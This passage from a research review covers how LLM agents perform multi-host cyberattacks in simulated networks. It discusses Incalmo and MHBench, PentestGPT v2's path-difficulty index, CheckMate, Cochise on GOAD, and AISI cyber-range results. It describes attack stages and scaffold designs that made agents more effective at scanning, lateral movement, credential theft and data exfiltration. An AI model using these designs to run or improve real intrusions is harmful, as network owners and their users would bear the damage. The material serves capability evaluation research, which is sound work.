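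Claude Opus 4.6 shows a similar discrepancy. It averaged 16 steps. At a constant rate, that average would predict about two complete attacks in ten runs, but the model completed none. Both models got further in their failed runs than the formula predicts.

However, ten runs are too few to reject a constant success rate. An agent that succeeds at each step 97.6 percent of the time would average 22 steps and finish 46 percent of its attacks. In a set of ten attacks, it would finish three or fewer about a quarter of the time. The steps are also not strictly sequential. If an agent can earn credit for later steps after missing an earlier one, its average will be higher than the formula predicts.

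Even in a strict sequence, an agent that never failed except at step 19, where it succeeded 30 percent of the time, would produce the same scores, finishing three attacks in ten and averaging 22 steps. Its chances at each step would still multiply, but its errors would all occur at one hard step instead of being small and spread along the chain. An agent with equally hard steps could double its completion rate to 60 percent by improving from 96.3 to 98.4 percent on every step. A later version of Mythos Preview reached that rate, finishing 6 of 10 runs, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The agent with one hard step would gain nothing from greater reliability on the other 31. Experiments that vary the model and the network design tend to find that difficulties cluster at steps involving credentials or movement between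 hosts, which suggests that real attacks have a few hard steps among many easier ones.

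## The view that agents work at too low a level of detail

An agent that attacks a network from a command line has to decide what to do next and also write every command, with all its settings. Singer and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, argue that combining these two jobs was a main reason agents failed on networks. With so many possible commands, a model often picks one that leads nowhere, or picks a useful one and gets the settings wrong. The researchers think such errors mattered less in earlier tests because the targets were small, but became a limiting factor in attacks across many hosts.

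If this view is right, a model should do much better when it only has to choose among a few broad tasks and other software writes the commands. Singer and colleagues built Incalmo, a system that works this way, and MHBench, a set of simulated networks to test it on.

### The MHBench networks

The November 2025 version of the study uses 40 networks of 22 to 50 hosts. Singer and colleagues designed ten by hand, partly from reports of real attacks. One imitates the Equifax network and stores credentials for 48 database hosts on one of its two web servers. Another draws on the attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, and requires the attacker to take over 15 hosts that operate critical equipment. In a third, the "chain", each of 25 hosts holds credentials for another.

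A program generated the other 30 networks, which resemble those of small companies. It creates two to four subnetworks of 7 to 15 hosts, makes one the outer subnetwork, and places the valuable data and critical hosts in the others. It then picks a known weakness or a misconfiguration for each hop on the way to these assets. A checker confirms that there is at least one valid path to every asset. In most of the networks, an attacker can't connect to the inner hosts directly and has to break into an outer one first. Peng and colleagues say this restriction is what forces an agent to plan an attack in stages.

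Nobody defends these networks, and the attacks need only publicly known vulnerabilities. An agent gets five 75-minute trials on each network and is scored on its best trial. Getting a single valuable asset counts as success, but the best earlier system succeeded on only 3 of the 40 networks. The earlier systems included PentestGPT, a research system from 2024, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

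### How agents failed at the command line

To see where the attacks failed, Singer and colleagues wrote a reference solution for each hand-designed network and compared the agents' logs with it. Copying all 48 databases in the Equifax network takes 246 small tasks in the reference solution. Across the ten networks, agents that wrote their own commands reached between 1 and 30 percent of the stages in the reference solutions, even in their best trials.

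Singer and colleagues then checked individual commands on two networks, the Equifax copy and a chain. Depending on the model and the network, 47 to 90 percent of the agents' attempts were irrelevant to the attack. They guessed passwords, looked for badly configured files and attacked services that had no weakness. They also carried out 6 to 41 percent of the relevant attempts incorrectly. If we combine the extremes of these ranges, between 6 and 50 percent of all attempts were both relevant and correct.

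A wrong command could also lead an agent to abandon a whole route into the network. In one case, a model scanned a host with the wrong settings, so the scan missed the host's vulnerabilities. The model then gave up on the host and tried other tactics instead of repeating the scan correctly.

The agents could also easily lose control of captured hosts, and losing one could cut off the hosts beyond it. Raw output also took up space in the context window. Singer and colleagues counted 54,000 tokens for 108 commands, or about 500 each. That would fill only about a quarter of a 200,000-token window, but the model would have had to pick out the few useful facts, such as a password or an address, from a lot of irrelevant text. At the same rate, a flawless attack on the whole Equifax network, with one command per task, would use about 123,000 tokens.

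The share of irrelevant attempts is hard to interpret without a human comparison. Singer and colleagues called an attempt irrelevant if the command and the host it ran on matched nothing in the reference solution, after checking by hand for alternative solutions. But fruitless attempts are normal on an unfamiliar network, so expert testers would also have a high share by this definition, and nobody measured how high. The share of wrongly written commands is better evidence for the view, because a command with the wrong settings is an error whatever the attacker knows about the network.

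Some of the failures also had little to do with passing between hosts. One of the hand-designed networks is a "star", a single network of 25 hosts, each with its own valuable data and a weakness that can be exploited remotely, so an attacker doesn't need to use one host to reach another. Breaking into one host and copying one file would have counted as a partial success. Yet the only success listed for models without Incalmo in Anthropic's first report on the research, published in June 2025, was a single file that Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied from a chain network.

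In a later comparison by Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a command line on the Equifax network, searched the machine it was attacking from, decided that the environment was too restricted, and gave up. It never scanned the target network, so it never discovered either web server. Badly written commands can't fully explain this failure, because the model had not attempted the obvious first stage of an attack.

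### How Incalmo divides the work

In Incalmo, the model still plans the attack and reacts to what it finds, but it can request only five kinds of task, which correspond roughly to the stages of a penetration test. Separate programs that don't use a language model carry out the tasks.

| Task the model can order | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Scan | Looks for hosts and vulnerable services in part of the network |
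| Move to a host | Tries to gain access, using a known weakness or stolen credentials |
| Escalate privileges | Tries to gain higher rights on a captured host |
| Find information | Searches a captured host for credentials and valuable data |
| Exfiltrate data | Finds the shortest route back to the attacker's machine and copies the data along it |

The model writes each order as a short Python function. If the function contains an error, Incalmo returns the error message so that the model can try again. To attack a host, the model only needs to name it. Incalmo then looks up the host's weakness and a matching exploit, which is ready-made code that takes advantage of that weakness.

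Incalmo also keeps a database of everything the attacker has learned about the network, including the hosts, their services and any credentials. The database updates after each task, so a credential found early remains available later even if the model has lost track of it. A separate service uses the database to work out possible routes to a host. It has almost no information at the start and finds more routes as the attack reveals more of the network. The model and the task programs can query both the database and the route-finding service.

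In one run on the Equifax network, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given a prompt with the goal, instructions for using Incalmo and the address range of the outer network, but no map or plan of attack. The model first tried to raise its privileges on its own attack machine, where it was already an administrator. It then ordered a scan, which found the two web servers, and took over one of them. A search of that server produced credentials for the 48 databases. The model used these to move to a database host, search it and copy its data. It then copied the other 47 databases. The whole attack took 54 minutes.

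Not counting a useless first step and queries to the database, the model needed only six orders to reach and copy the first database. It could then repeat the same kinds of order for the rest, and because its orders are functions, it could issue many at once. This suggests that Incalmo works partly by reducing the number of decisions the model has to get right. An agent that is 99 percent reliable at each step and cannot retry would complete all 246 small tasks about 8 percent of the time, but would get ten decisions right about 90 percent of the time. This gain depends on programs that reliably carry out the model's orders.

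### Results with Incalmo

With Incalmo, models obtained at least one valuable asset on 37 of the 40 networks, but they obtained every asset on only 9. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost less than $15 in model fees.

The first tests, which used only the ten hand-designed networks, showed a similar pattern. In Anthropic's June 2025 report, six models together compromised five networks fully and four partly. All six got at least some of the data on the Equifax network. Singer and colleagues found that four of them reached more than 99 percent of the stages in the reference solution for that network, but only 0.8 percent when they had to write their own commands.

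With Incalmo, small models completed all the goals on 5 of the 10 hand-designed networks, while larger models without it completed all the goals on none. Claude 3.5 Haiku used Incalmo to copy all 25 files on the chain network, where the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet had copied one when working from the command line. Singer and colleagues conclude that the level of detail at which a model works mattered more than its size. This comparison can't show that planning is easy for small models in general, because Incalmo's programs also gave them expert knowledge.

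These figures show each model's best trial, but the models were less reliable across trials. On the Equifax network, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each obtained some data in all five trials, and Gemini 1.5 Pro copied all the data in four of five. Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Colonial Pipeline network was the only pairing of model and network to succeed completely in all five trials.

### What happens without parts of Incalmo

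Incalmo changes several things at once, so a high score with it doesn't show which change mattered. Singer and colleagues therefore removed parts of it and repeated the tests on some or all of the hand-designed networks.

The first test replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 ready-made low-level actions, such as reading a file or exploiting one specific flaw. These actions mirrored the ones that Incalmo's programs use, and the models could still query the database and the route-finding service. None of the nine models obtained a single asset on any of the ten networks.

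The strongest evidence for this view is that the models still failed to assemble an attack from small actions when they no longer had to write exploits or get complicated settings right. However, the restriction to a fixed list of 19 actions may also have contributed, because it prevented the models from improvising. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had partly succeeded on the chain network from an ordinary command line, but failed there when limited to the list.

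Removing the models' access to the database and the route-finding service reduced performance less. Models still succeeded on some networks, although each succeeded on one to five fewer. GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, partly succeeded on only two. But the programs that carried out the tasks could still use the record of the attack. The test therefore shows that models made better choices when they could query the record, but not how an agent would do if no part of the system kept one.

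In the last test, the model planned with the same five tasks, but other copies of a language model carried them out instead of Incalmo's programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did both the planning and the execution on three networks, with up to ten exchanges per task. When language models replaced all the programs, the system obtained no assets on any network.

Results were better when a language model replaced one of Incalmo's programs at a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly succeeded on all three networks when a language model handled movement between hosts and Incalmo's programs did the rest. Singer and colleagues thought language models also showed promise at scanning, escalating privileges and copying data out. They did not list searching a captured host for information. This fits what Liu and colleagues saw in their cyber ranges, where agents broke into a wiki server but failed to find the credentials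 stored on it.

A language model can repeatedly fail to complete an attack even if it usually succeeds at each task. If it carried out each of the six orders before the first stolen database correctly 60 percent of the time, it would complete all six in less than 5 percent of attempts. So the last test doesn't show that the model was hopeless at any particular task.

### Abstraction or prepared programs?

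Incalmo's success might show that models can plan network attacks once they work at the right level of detail, or only that they succeed when someone else has already solved the hard parts. Singer and colleagues assembled Incalmo's nine exploits by hand. These were enough for MHBench because the same team designed both Incalmo and the benchmark. Anthropic acknowledged in its first report that some of the tools had been built with the test scenarios in mind and that attackers would need to add others to threaten real networks.

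The tests on the hand-designed networks allow a rough separation of the two explanations. The table gives the number of networks on which at least one of the tested models obtained an asset:

| | Prepared programs carry out the steps | A language model carries out the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Model plans with five high-level tasks | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Model plans with low-level actions | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

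Prepared programs did not help when the model had to choose among low-level actions, and high-level tasks did not help when the model had to carry them out itself. The models of early 2025 apparently needed both, so it makes little sense, at least for them, to ask how much of the success is due to each. The comparison is also uneven, because the top-right figure comes from one model on three networks, while the figures in the left column come from nine models on ten networks.

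Singer and colleagues answer the objection about prepared programs with the 19-action test, in which the models had the same building blocks and still failed. They also say the programs don't contain a solution to any particular network. A program takes the addresses, services and credentials it needs from the database, which the model has to fill by exploring. If Incalmo has no exploit for a weakness in a network, the attack through that weakness fails, but developers can add exploits from existing public collections or use a language model as a fallback.

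Part of this reply is supported by the runs that succeeded when a language model moved between hosts without the program that normally supplies the nine exploits for breaking into them. The small collection of exploits therefore can't be the whole explanation. But falling back on a language model is a weaker option than it sounds, since a system in which language models carried out every task failed completely. Incalmo would have to use this fallback repeatedly in a network full of unfamiliar weaknesses.

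*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) describes a system that also chooses from predefined attack actions, but for a different reason. Each action is small and tied to a particular tool or module. The stated reason for using them is that general-purpose agents don't know enough about specialised tools and make mistakes when they write commands. Most commands keep the same structure from one target to the next, so a template avoids many errors. On this account, prepared actions mainly supply missing knowledge, and they can be useful without being high-level.

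Anthropic's comparison of two models on the Equifax network also suggests a lack of skill. Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could plan the attack once Incalmo handled the details, but did not know enough to recognise the web server's weakness and could not write a working exploit. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do both, and it completed the attack with standard tools in two of five trials. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent without Incalmo took 67 of 164 flags on eight MHBench networks.

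If better skills reduce the need for Incalmo, then low-level commands were an obstacle only for models that made too many errors with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failure even to scan the target network suggests that Incalmo may also have helped by giving the model an outline of a network attack, since its short menu of tasks begins with scanning and ends with copying data. Some of what looks like the model's own strategy may therefore have come from the menu. Singer and colleagues' tests can't separate this effect from the benefit of having fewer choices, because removing the high-level tasks also removed the outline.

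### Is lost information the problem?

Singer and colleagues' complaint about raw output suggests a simpler remedy, which is to improve only the agent's memory. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) tried this with two versions of PentestGPT in *Big Enough to Break Out*. They had good reason to expect an improvement, since the model in PentestGPT's original evaluation failed most often because it lost track of earlier findings.

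One version was an older design that used the open model Kimi K2.5, with a person running the commands it proposed. The other was a newer, autonomous design that used Claude Opus 4.8. Lovelace and colleagues gave each a store of notes about what the agent had already examined, which the planning model could consult before choosing its next action. They tested both versions with and without the notes on three deliberately vulnerable machines.

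The notes did not improve the outcome for either version. In the older design, the notes nearly tripled the time the model spent reasoning in each cycle. In the stalled runs that Lovelace and colleagues could review, the agent usually had the evidence it needed but never turned it into a specific idea for an attack. The researchers concluded that planning was probably a bigger limitation than memory.

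These results don't transfer easily to networks. The newer version solved all three machines without the notes, so its success rate couldn't improve, and it already stored its findings in a database. Each target was also a single machine, where an agent has far fewer facts to remember than on a network with 48 sets of credentials. But the stalled runs show that an agent can fail even when it has the relevant information. Incalmo's database may have helped more by organising facts than by preserving them, since the model could look up which hosts it controlled or which routes were open.

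### The networks that Incalmo did not solve

The three networks on which Incalmo obtained nothing all needed scans from more than one place. Singer and colleagues use a hand-designed network of 40 hosts in four subnetworks to explain the difficulty. A scan from outside reveals the vulnerable web servers, but the attacker has to scan again from inside to find a database management server. Even the best models didn't run the second scan, because other possible targets distracted them. Their best attempt reached 48 percent of the stages in the reference solution.

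Incalmo's high-level tasks include everything an attacker needs here. A model can order a scan from any host it controls, as an expert would after entering a new part of the network. However, the route-finding service did not represent the firewalls between subnetworks or the rule that some hosts are reachable only from the same subnetwork, so its output gave the model no indication that a scan from a newly captured host could reveal more of the network. Singer and colleagues hope adding this information will help.

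A poor record of the network can't explain all the incomplete attacks, though. On many of the networks where Incalmo only partly succeeded, the model obtained one asset and stopped. In many of these trials, the route-finding service would have given it more targets if it had asked. Singer and colleagues suspect that models don't make good use of the service because they have seen few examples of multi-host attacks in training. Models also wasted effort on hosts they already controlled. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku spent 35 of its 75 minutes breaking into all 15 web servers on a network twice before it turned to the databases.

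## The view that agents misjudge which paths are worth pursuing

Claude 3.5 Haiku wasted effort on the web servers because it chose the wrong targets. Badly written commands can't be the cause, since Incalmo's programs carried out the attacks. Deng and colleagues studied failed runs and argue that such choices are the main reason agents fail at long attacks. An agent can't tell whether a path needs 3 more steps or 30, so it may use up its budget on a dead end while an easier path stays open. The researchers then built an agent that estimates the difficulty of each path as it works.

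### Two classes of failure

Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs, 40 from each of the five published systems in their baseline comparison. Two researchers classified the failures independently, then settled their disagreements. They called a failure a capability gap if the agent had the right idea but couldn't carry it out, for example because it lacked a tool. They called it a complexity barrier if the agent had already used its tools successfully in the same run but lost its way among the possible attacks.

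| Class | Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap (42%) | Missing tool or wrongly written command | 26% |
| | Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Complexity barrier (58%) | Forgotten context | 18% |
| | Premature commitment | 16% |
| | Unbalanced exploration | 12% |
| | Broken chain | 12% |

Forgotten context means that the agent no longer has the credentials it found earlier when it needs them. Premature commitment means that it pursues one attack in depth before looking for easier ones. In unbalanced exploration, it keeps gathering information and never acts on it. In a broken chain, it completes individual stages but fails to connect them.

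The mix of failures changes with the length of the task. On the short XBOW web tasks, 68 percent of failures were capability gaps, which better tools resolve, according to Deng and colleagues. On the GOAD network, 79 percent were complexity barriers, which they say persist whatever tools the agent has. If so, better tools could keep raising an agent's web scores but barely improve its performance on a network.

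The researchers' own tests suggest that better tools resolve far fewer than 68 percent of web failures. When they gave PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked, its web score rose from 27 to 38 percent, but resolving 68 percent of the failures would have raised it to about 77 percent. An agent that gets a command right may get stuck at the next obstacle, so we can't tell from the first failure's cause whether the run would otherwise have succeeded.

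Not all the complexity barriers come from misjudging paths. Premature commitment and unbalanced exploration clearly do, but together they make up 28 percent of failures. Forgotten context looks more like a memory problem. Deng and colleagues connect it to difficulty by arguing that an agent can't foresee when it will start to forget if it doesn't track how full its context window is. But a scaffold can keep credentials in a database, as Incalmo does, without estimating the difficulty of anything.

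### Rabbit holes on a Windows network

An earlier experiment on GOAD offers more direct evidence of poor choices. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) tested Cochise, the agent built for Windows networks that Deng and colleagues later included in their comparison. It started on a machine inside the network, as if an attacker had already got in. OpenAI's o1 did the planning and kept a tree-shaped list of tasks and findings, while GPT-4o wrote and ran the commands for one task at a time. Cochise captured at least one user account in each of six two-hour runs, with an average of 1.8 accounts per run.

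In every run, the planner also went down a rabbit hole, which Happe and Cito define as issuing the same task repeatedly, for example more than five times in a row. It kept trying to crack a password that was too strong, or to decode an encrypted password file. By the end of a run, Cochise had recorded an average of 6.5 concrete leads that it never followed up. The leads were still in its plan, so forgetting can't explain why the planner passed over them. The two-hour limit may explain some, since a lead found near the end would stay open under any strategy.

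Cochise also wrote invalid commands, 35.9 percent of the total on average, although it repaired many of them after reading the error messages. Its planner sometimes told GPT-4o to crack a captured password hash, a scrambled form of the password, without giving it the hash. GPT-4o began each task with no memory of the previous ones, so it had to search for the hash or capture it again. Because a single run could suffer from bad commands, lost information and poor choices at once, assigning one cause to each failure, as Deng and colleagues did, is partly a matter of judgement.

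Professional testers told Happe and Cito in an earlier interview study that they, too, spend too long on unproductive leads. As a remedy, the two researchers suggest limiting how many rounds in a row the planner may spend on one attack before it has to try another lead.

### Scoring the difficulty of a path

A fixed limit treats an attack that is nearly finished in the same way as a hopeless one. Deng and colleagues want the agent to weigh the evidence, as an experienced tester does. A tester who has failed with five exploits tries something else, while one who has confirmed that a service is vulnerable goes ahead. Their agent, PentestGPT v2, uses four signals, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

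- H is the horizon, the number of steps the model thinks remain, rescaled so that the shortest open path gets 0 and the longest gets 1.
- E is the average strength of the evidence along the path. A guess scores 0.3, a plausible weakness 0.5, a confirmed weakness with an available exploit 0.8, and working credentials or access 1.
- C is the context load, the fraction of the context window already in use.
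- S is the success rate of the agent's actions on the path so far, with a correction for small numbers. In the usual form of this correction, an untried path starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.2 after three straight failures.

The agent combines them into a difficulty index:

0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

Above 0.6, the agent gathers more information. Below 0.3, it commits to the attack. In between, the language model sees the scores and decides.

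Suppose a path looks long (H = 0.8), the evidence for it is weak (E = 0.4), the context window is half full (C = 0.5) and most attempts have failed (S = 0.2). The index is 0.24 + 0.18 + 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.68, so the agent should find out more before attacking. A second path has the same context load but H = 0.3, E = 0.9 and S = 0.7. Its index is 0.09 + 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.28, so the agent commits.

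The horizon estimate comes from the language model itself, which is odd if agents can't judge how long a path is. In a pilot study of 50 runs on a separate copy of GOAD, GPT-4o's estimates were wrong by 4.2 steps on average, a large error when a whole attack takes five to ten steps. But the model ranked paths fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 between the estimated and true order. The problem is therefore narrower than Deng and colleagues' diagnosis suggests. GPT-4o could usefully compare path lengths, but the older systems never prompted for such comparisons or used them to decide when to stop.

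The evidence score, E, has a drawback on long paths because it is an average. In the paper's example, an agent identifies a service, matches its version to known flaws, finds a login page and confirms a weakness there. These findings score 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, so E is 0.475. The earlier uncertainty no longer matters once the agent has confirmed the weakness, but it still lowers the score.

The agent abandons a branch if the index stays above 0.8 after at least three attempts. No piece of evidence scores below 0.3, so even the longest path with no successes can only reach an index of 0.71 + 0.2C, where C is the fraction of the context window in use. However often the agent has failed, the index can't pass 0.8 until the context window is more than 45 percent full.

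### Searching with the index

PentestGPT v2 stores its options in an attack tree outside the model's context. Each branch is a line of attack made up of known facts, untested ideas and actions with their results. The branch also has a promise score, which starts as the model's estimate of the chance of success. After each action, the agent moves this score 30 percent of the way towards 1 for a success, 0.5 for a partial success or 0.1 for a failure. A score of 0.5 falls to 0.38 after one failure and to about 0.30 after two. When the agent chooses where to work next, it adds a bonus for branches it has seldom tried and subtracts half the difficulty index.

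Some features of the tree are designed for networks. When the agent takes over a host, that host becomes the root of a new part of the tree, so the agent can plan from its new position. When it finds credentials, it attaches them to relevant ideas elsewhere in the tree and reconsiders abandoned branches that they might open. An attacker at Equifax would have needed to reconsider such branches after finding the repository of passwords.

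A separate database records hosts, services, credentials, open sessions and vulnerabilities. For each decision, the model receives only the facts relevant to the current branch, with short summaries of neighbouring ones. The agent starts compressing older material as the context window approaches 40 percent full. Deng and colleagues chose that limit after giving three older models 50 instructions about GOAD, padded with realistic tool output. The models followed 94 percent of the instructions when the window was 40 percent full, 78 percent when it was 60 percent full and 61 percent when it was 80 percent full.

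### What each part added

Deng and colleagues started with an agent that had only a command line and added the parts one at a time. All four versions used GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. The tools were 38 standard security programs with fixed input and output formats, plus general documentation.

| Version of the agent | Web tasks solved (of 104) | Single machines taken over (of 13) | Network hosts taken over (of 5) |
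|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With tools and search | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With tools, search and memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tools helped most on the web tasks and not at all on the network, as expected from the two classes of failure. With the same model, the four older systems in this round compromised one or two network hosts, so their more elaborate designs gave them no advantage there over the plain command-line agent.

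The table doesn't isolate the improvement that comes from estimating difficulty. The search step adds the tree and the index together, and memory is added last, so no version has memory without search. Lovelace and colleagues saw no benefit on single machines from adding notes to other versions of PentestGPT, and here memory gained only one machine of 13. But memory by itself might have raised the network score.

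A tuning test comes closer to isolating the index's effect. When the researchers stopped subtracting the index from a branch's score, the share of subtasks the agent completed fell from 73.8 to 68.4 percent. The agent still used the index for its other decisions, so the full effect could be larger. However, this test used the same 30 runs on which the researchers had tuned the system. They also report that adding difficulty assessment cut the rate of complexity barriers from 58 to 27 percent and left capability gaps unchanged, but they don't break these results down by benchmark.

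As intended, PentestGPT v2 switched paths sooner than the original PentestGPT and explored more of them. On the 13 single machines, the original followed a path for 12.4 steps on average before switching, and explored 3.2 branches per machine. PentestGPT v2 switched after 5.1 steps and explored 7.8 branches. On one machine, the original found password hashes and failed 47 times to crack them. PentestGPT v2 also failed at first, but the rising difficulty index prompted it to look for another way past the login, and it eventually took over the machine. It got the idea for the alternative from its documentation, which was better than the original's.

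An agent that switches paths sooner can abandon the right one. Of the single machines, PentestGPT v2 never took over only one, which ran a game service with an undocumented protocol. The agent found the service, failed three times to attack it and abandoned the branch, although this was the weakness it needed. The index can't distinguish an unfamiliar path from a hopeless one, because both have repeated failures and a long estimated horizon. Deng and colleagues see the same limit in the three machines their agent failed to solve in the live Hack The Box season, all of which had one of the two highest difficulty ratings.

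The remaining failure on GOAD had a different cause. PentestGPT v2 identified the right chain of attacks for the fifth host but ran out of tokens before carrying it out.

### Combining language models with classical planners

Another response to poor planning is to have a classical planner do much of it instead of the language model. A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. For example, having a password might be an effect of searching one host and a precondition for entering another. If the available actions can reach the goal, the planner will find a sequence that does, without leaving out a necessary step or including one whose preconditions aren't met.

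Ordinary classical planning assumes complete knowledge of the situation and of what each action will do, which an attacker doesn't have. *From Sands to Mansions* (2024), which used classical planning to imitate known attacks, listed incomplete knowledge and uncertain effects among the obstacles to using the method in real penetration tests.

CheckMate, the system in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, deals with this by planning again after every action. The planner lists all the actions possible given the known facts. A language model picks one, and an agent carries it out. Another call to a language model, or a simple set of rules, then turns the output into facts that the planner can use. The planner doesn't need a scan's results specified in advance, because they are added after the scan runs.

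CheckMate's developers compared it with Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 120 vulnerable applications. Claude Code often switched between lines of attack without finishing them. In one case it abandoned a scan that had failed only because it lacked permissions, wrote its own replacement, and took 26 steps to carry out an attack that CheckMate completed in three. On 20 tasks that both systems could solve, CheckMate cost 53 percent less and took 54 percent less time. In a consistency test that gave each system three attempts per task, CheckMate succeeded every time, while Claude Code failed at least once on a quarter of the tasks.

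Part of the gain comes from keeping any structured plan. Claude Code became more efficient when it had to maintain a detailed plan in a file, though CheckMate remained cheaper and faster. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) likewise concludes that explicit planning structures reduce invented actions and help agents complete more tasks. It adds that the task tree in the original PentestGPT can't easily represent parallel tasks or a return to an earlier point. Attackers need both on a network, where they return to reconnaissance with each new host.

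CheckMate only partly addresses the problem that Deng and colleagues describe. Its planner prevents the agent from overlooking or repeating an action, but the language model still chooses which possible action is most promising. A large network could offer many actions, and a model that judges them badly could try them in a poor order. CheckMate's developers didn't test this, because each target was a single application and may have offered no route to another host. The planner can also use only the actions and facts that its developers have described. Incalmo's route-finding service had a similar limitation, because it took no account of firewalls.

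### Would a stronger model remove the problem?

Deng and colleagues say that stronger models alone won't remove complexity barriers, because these come from the structure of the task. Their best evidence is that, with the leading models of late 2025, the older systems still compromised at most two hosts on GOAD, while PentestGPT v2 compromised three or four with the same models. With GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, it compromised the same four hosts in all three trials, so luck is unlikely to explain that score.

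But the gains are small in absolute terms. Search and memory, the two parts of the new design, each added one host, on one network. Turning on extended reasoning, which changes only how the model works, also helped PentestGPT v2 gain one host, with either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

The tuning is a lesser concern. Deng and colleagues set the weights and thresholds with GPT-4o on 30 runs against other machines, and equal weights would have done only 2.6 percentage points worse on those runs. But they set the context limit and checked the horizon estimates on separate copies of GOAD, so the design wasn't wholly independent of the network where it had its most striking result. The age of the models matters more, since newer ones completed whole cyber ranges in 2026 with simple scaffolds.

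Planning seems to depend on the model. In early trials of Cochise, Happe and Cito found that the agent couldn't complete attacks with several steps when GPT-4o updated the plan, whereas o1 could combine findings into short chains.

The strongest evidence against the need for a difficulty index comes from a later version of the same agent. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) describe a scaffold of only 630 lines of code with no such index. They ran it on GOAD five times with Gemini 3 Flash and five times with Claude Opus 4.7. GOAD has three domains, which are groups of accounts and machines under common administration. Each model took over at least one domain in every run and all three domains in three of its five runs. Opus captured accounts more than twice as fast as Gemini, but cost about $21 an hour, compared with less than $2 for Gemini.

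Each domain has its own controlling server, so an agent that takes all three domains has taken at least three hosts. Deng and colleagues had recorded two hosts for an earlier Cochise. An agent that doesn't score its paths can therefore take more than two. Both tests used Gemini 3 Flash, so a stronger model can't explain the improvement. The newer Cochise has a separate store for findings and captured accounts, which the 2025 version lacked, and the two tests may have differed in time limits and instructions.

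Happe and Cito expect agents to need less scaffolding as models improve, but in their pilot tests, a general coding agent with no way to manage a long run did worse. It gained initial access on GOAD but never progressed to a multi-stage attack. They caution that they tested only one pairing of scaffold and model at one point in time. If the result holds more widely, an agent on this network needs a lasting record of its attack more than a difficulty score for each path.

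## The view that stronger models and larger budgets close the gap

AISI tests models with very little scaffolding. The model works in a loop with a command line, and when the text grows too long, it replaces the earlier turns with a summary. No other program ranks attack paths or carries out attacks for it. With this setup, a model completed a whole simulated network attack in April 2026, and at least four more models had done so by August. This suggests that the agents of 2025 failed mainly because their models were too weak, and perhaps because evaluators stopped them too early.

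### The two ranges

AISI's first results come from two cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 hosts in four subnetworks. The agent starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely, in a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, the attack begins with reconnaissance and web attacks, continues with stolen credentials and lateral movement, then tampers with the company's software build system and ends with taking data. The later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

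"Cooling Tower" has only seven steps and ends in an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a plant. Neither range has active defenders, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms.

| Model | AISI's report | Completed The Last Ones | Average steps (of 32) | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 | No |
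| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | – | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 | – |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the first GPT-5.5 result, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the May results. A joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), found that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones by August. The best two completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 runs.

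With only ten runs per model, some differences could be due to chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still come out ahead by this much or more about one time in five. The newer version's three completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference between Opus 4.6, which completed no attacks, and the newer Mythos Preview, which completed six. If those two models were equally good, a difference that large would occur less than once in a hundred times.

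Cooling Tower was the harder range despite having only seven steps, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. If all steps in a range were equally hard, the newer Mythos Preview would have failed about 16 percent of the steps in Cooling Tower and 1.6 percent of those in The Last Ones. AISI reported that the first version got stuck in the part of Cooling Tower that consists of ordinary computers, so the industrial equipment wasn't the obstacle.

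### What a larger token budget buys

AISI caps each run on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. Its standard cap for isolated tasks, which it calls narrow tasks, is 2.5 million. If each command and its output take 2,000 tokens, an agent that rereads all its earlier work at every turn reaches the smaller cap after about 50 commands. Summaries allow longer runs by limiting how much the model rereads. In the main experiment of *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the model summarised its earlier work once the text passed 130,000 tokens. With the same limit, 100 million tokens would allow at least 750 turns on The Last Ones.

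AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model completed The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten separate runs of 10 million tokens would therefore all have failed to complete the attack, although together they would have used as many tokens as one run of 100 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that even the best models couldn't complete it. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps when it reached the cap of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects a larger budget would have helped further.

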